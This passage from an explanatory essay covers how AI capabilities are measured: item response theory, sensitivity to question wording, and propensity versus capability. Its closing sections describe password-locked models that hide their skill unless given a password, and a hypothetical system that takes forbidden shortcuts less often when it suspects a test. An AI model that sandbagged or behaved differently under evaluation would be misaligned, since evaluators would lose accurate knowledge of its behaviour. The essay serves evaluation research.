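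Jo and Wilson report a case of this second kind. One of their models was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm-recognition task, but its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because the word-category questions were harder. Their method estimated difficulty from the models' answers, so "harder" means harder for the models in the study. The two theories generally ranked the models in similar orders.

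Repeated runs can test whether one ability and one difficulty per question are enough to predict how often a system succeeds. The formula gives a system the same chance of success on all questions with the same difficulty and discrimination. GPT-5 always solved some of METR's two-hour tasks and never solved others, so human working time clearly doesn't capture everything that makes those tasks easy or hard for it.

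### Reworded questions

Classical test theory and item response theory treat the leftover variation as random error. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate this assumption, because the wording of a question can systematically raise or lower a system's score. More runs with the same wording don't remove the effect, as with Messing's prompt wordings.

To measure the effect, they tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as choosing a rhyming word, judging causes and detecting sarcasm. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its average accuracy over 20 rewordings of each one, using 20 answers per question in both cases. The two accuracies differed by up to 15 percentage points, and which was higher depended on the model as well as the task. On rhymes, one Llama model did worse with the original wording, while one Qwen and one Gemma model did better.

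Rewording also changed some rankings. On the task about causes, smaller Qwen and Gemma models beat larger ones from the same families on the original questions but lost to them on the reworded ones. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the differences were mostly between 0 and 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions.

Sampling noise can't explain a 15-point difference, because even the smallest task had 146 questions and so 2,920 answers for each version. Faulty rewordings might explain part of it. In one printed example, the original question asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare", but the rewording offers "bear" and "wear", which both rhyme with it.

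Jo and Wilson's second result is weaker evidence. They measured how much performance on individual rewordings differed from a question's average, and found differences of 10 to 50 points. They appear to have collected one answer per rewording. If so, a model that ignored the wording and guessed between two options would also have an expected difference of nearly 50 points, so this measure mixes sensitivity to wording with randomness.

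### Capability and propensity

A system can also fail a task because of what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such a tendency a *propensity*. More capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1 per cent chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). An overly cautious system takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, though both may be able to calculate these averages.

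They therefore give each question an "ideal band" with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If θ is now the strength of the propensity and σ(x) stands for 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The factor A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. Without an upper limit, the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

One study instructed 12 language models to be more or less cautious, sociable, willing to answer beyond their knowledge, or likely to prefer red to blue. In most cases the measured propensity closely followed the instruction. A propensity measured under one prompt therefore describes the model with that prompt, and may differ under another.

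They then trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. It used ratings of the capabilities each question required, with or without ratings of the propensities. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, adding the propensities improved predictions slightly, by 0.019, for benchmarks the program had not trained on. For benchmarks it had trained on, the gain was 0.0015, which could be due to chance. The experiment used question-and-answer tests rather than agents with long tasks.

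The distinction matters more when the result is something a developer wants to prevent. The rate of a harmful action is

P(action) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

A success rate of 0.5 per cent could come from a system that almost never tries but always succeeds, or from one that always tries but almost always fails. The first lacks inclination rather than ability, so a new prompt could be enough to change its behaviour. The second would become far more dangerous if its skills improved. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat, but doesn't measure how well they could.

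### When a system recognises a test

Repeated runs estimate how a system behaves under test conditions. If the system can tell a test from ordinary use and acts differently when tested, the average converges on a number that doesn't apply to ordinary use.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues created an extreme case by training language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A tester without the password would measure the weaker performance, no matter how many runs they did. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the full performance. The models probably had the skill already, since so few examples are unlikely to teach it.

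On the success view, whether a locked model has the ability depends on whether situations with the password are relevant. They are relevant to a safety tester who worries that someone else might find the password, but not to a customer who will never have it. Storrs‑Fox's approach leads more directly to the safety tester's answer, that the model has the ability, because its success with the password isn't fragile. This assumes that a prompt with the password counts as a realistic way of using the model.

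A system might instead behave *better* when it suspects a test. Suppose it takes a forbidden shortcut in 0.5 per cent of runs that it regards as tests and in 5 per cent of the others. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of test runs, the measured rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

In ordinary use, where the system suspects a test only 10 per cent of the time, the rate is 4.55 per cent, almost five times the 0.95 per cent measured in testing. A million test runs would give a very narrow confidence interval around the lower figure.

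If testers can sort the runs by whether the system suspected a test, they can estimate a success rate for each group and weight the two rates by how often the system is expected to suspect a test in real use. The system's written reasoning sometimes reveals its suspicion, but it can also react to signs of a test without mentioning them. The runs don't need sorting if the test resembles real work so closely that the system can't tell the difference.
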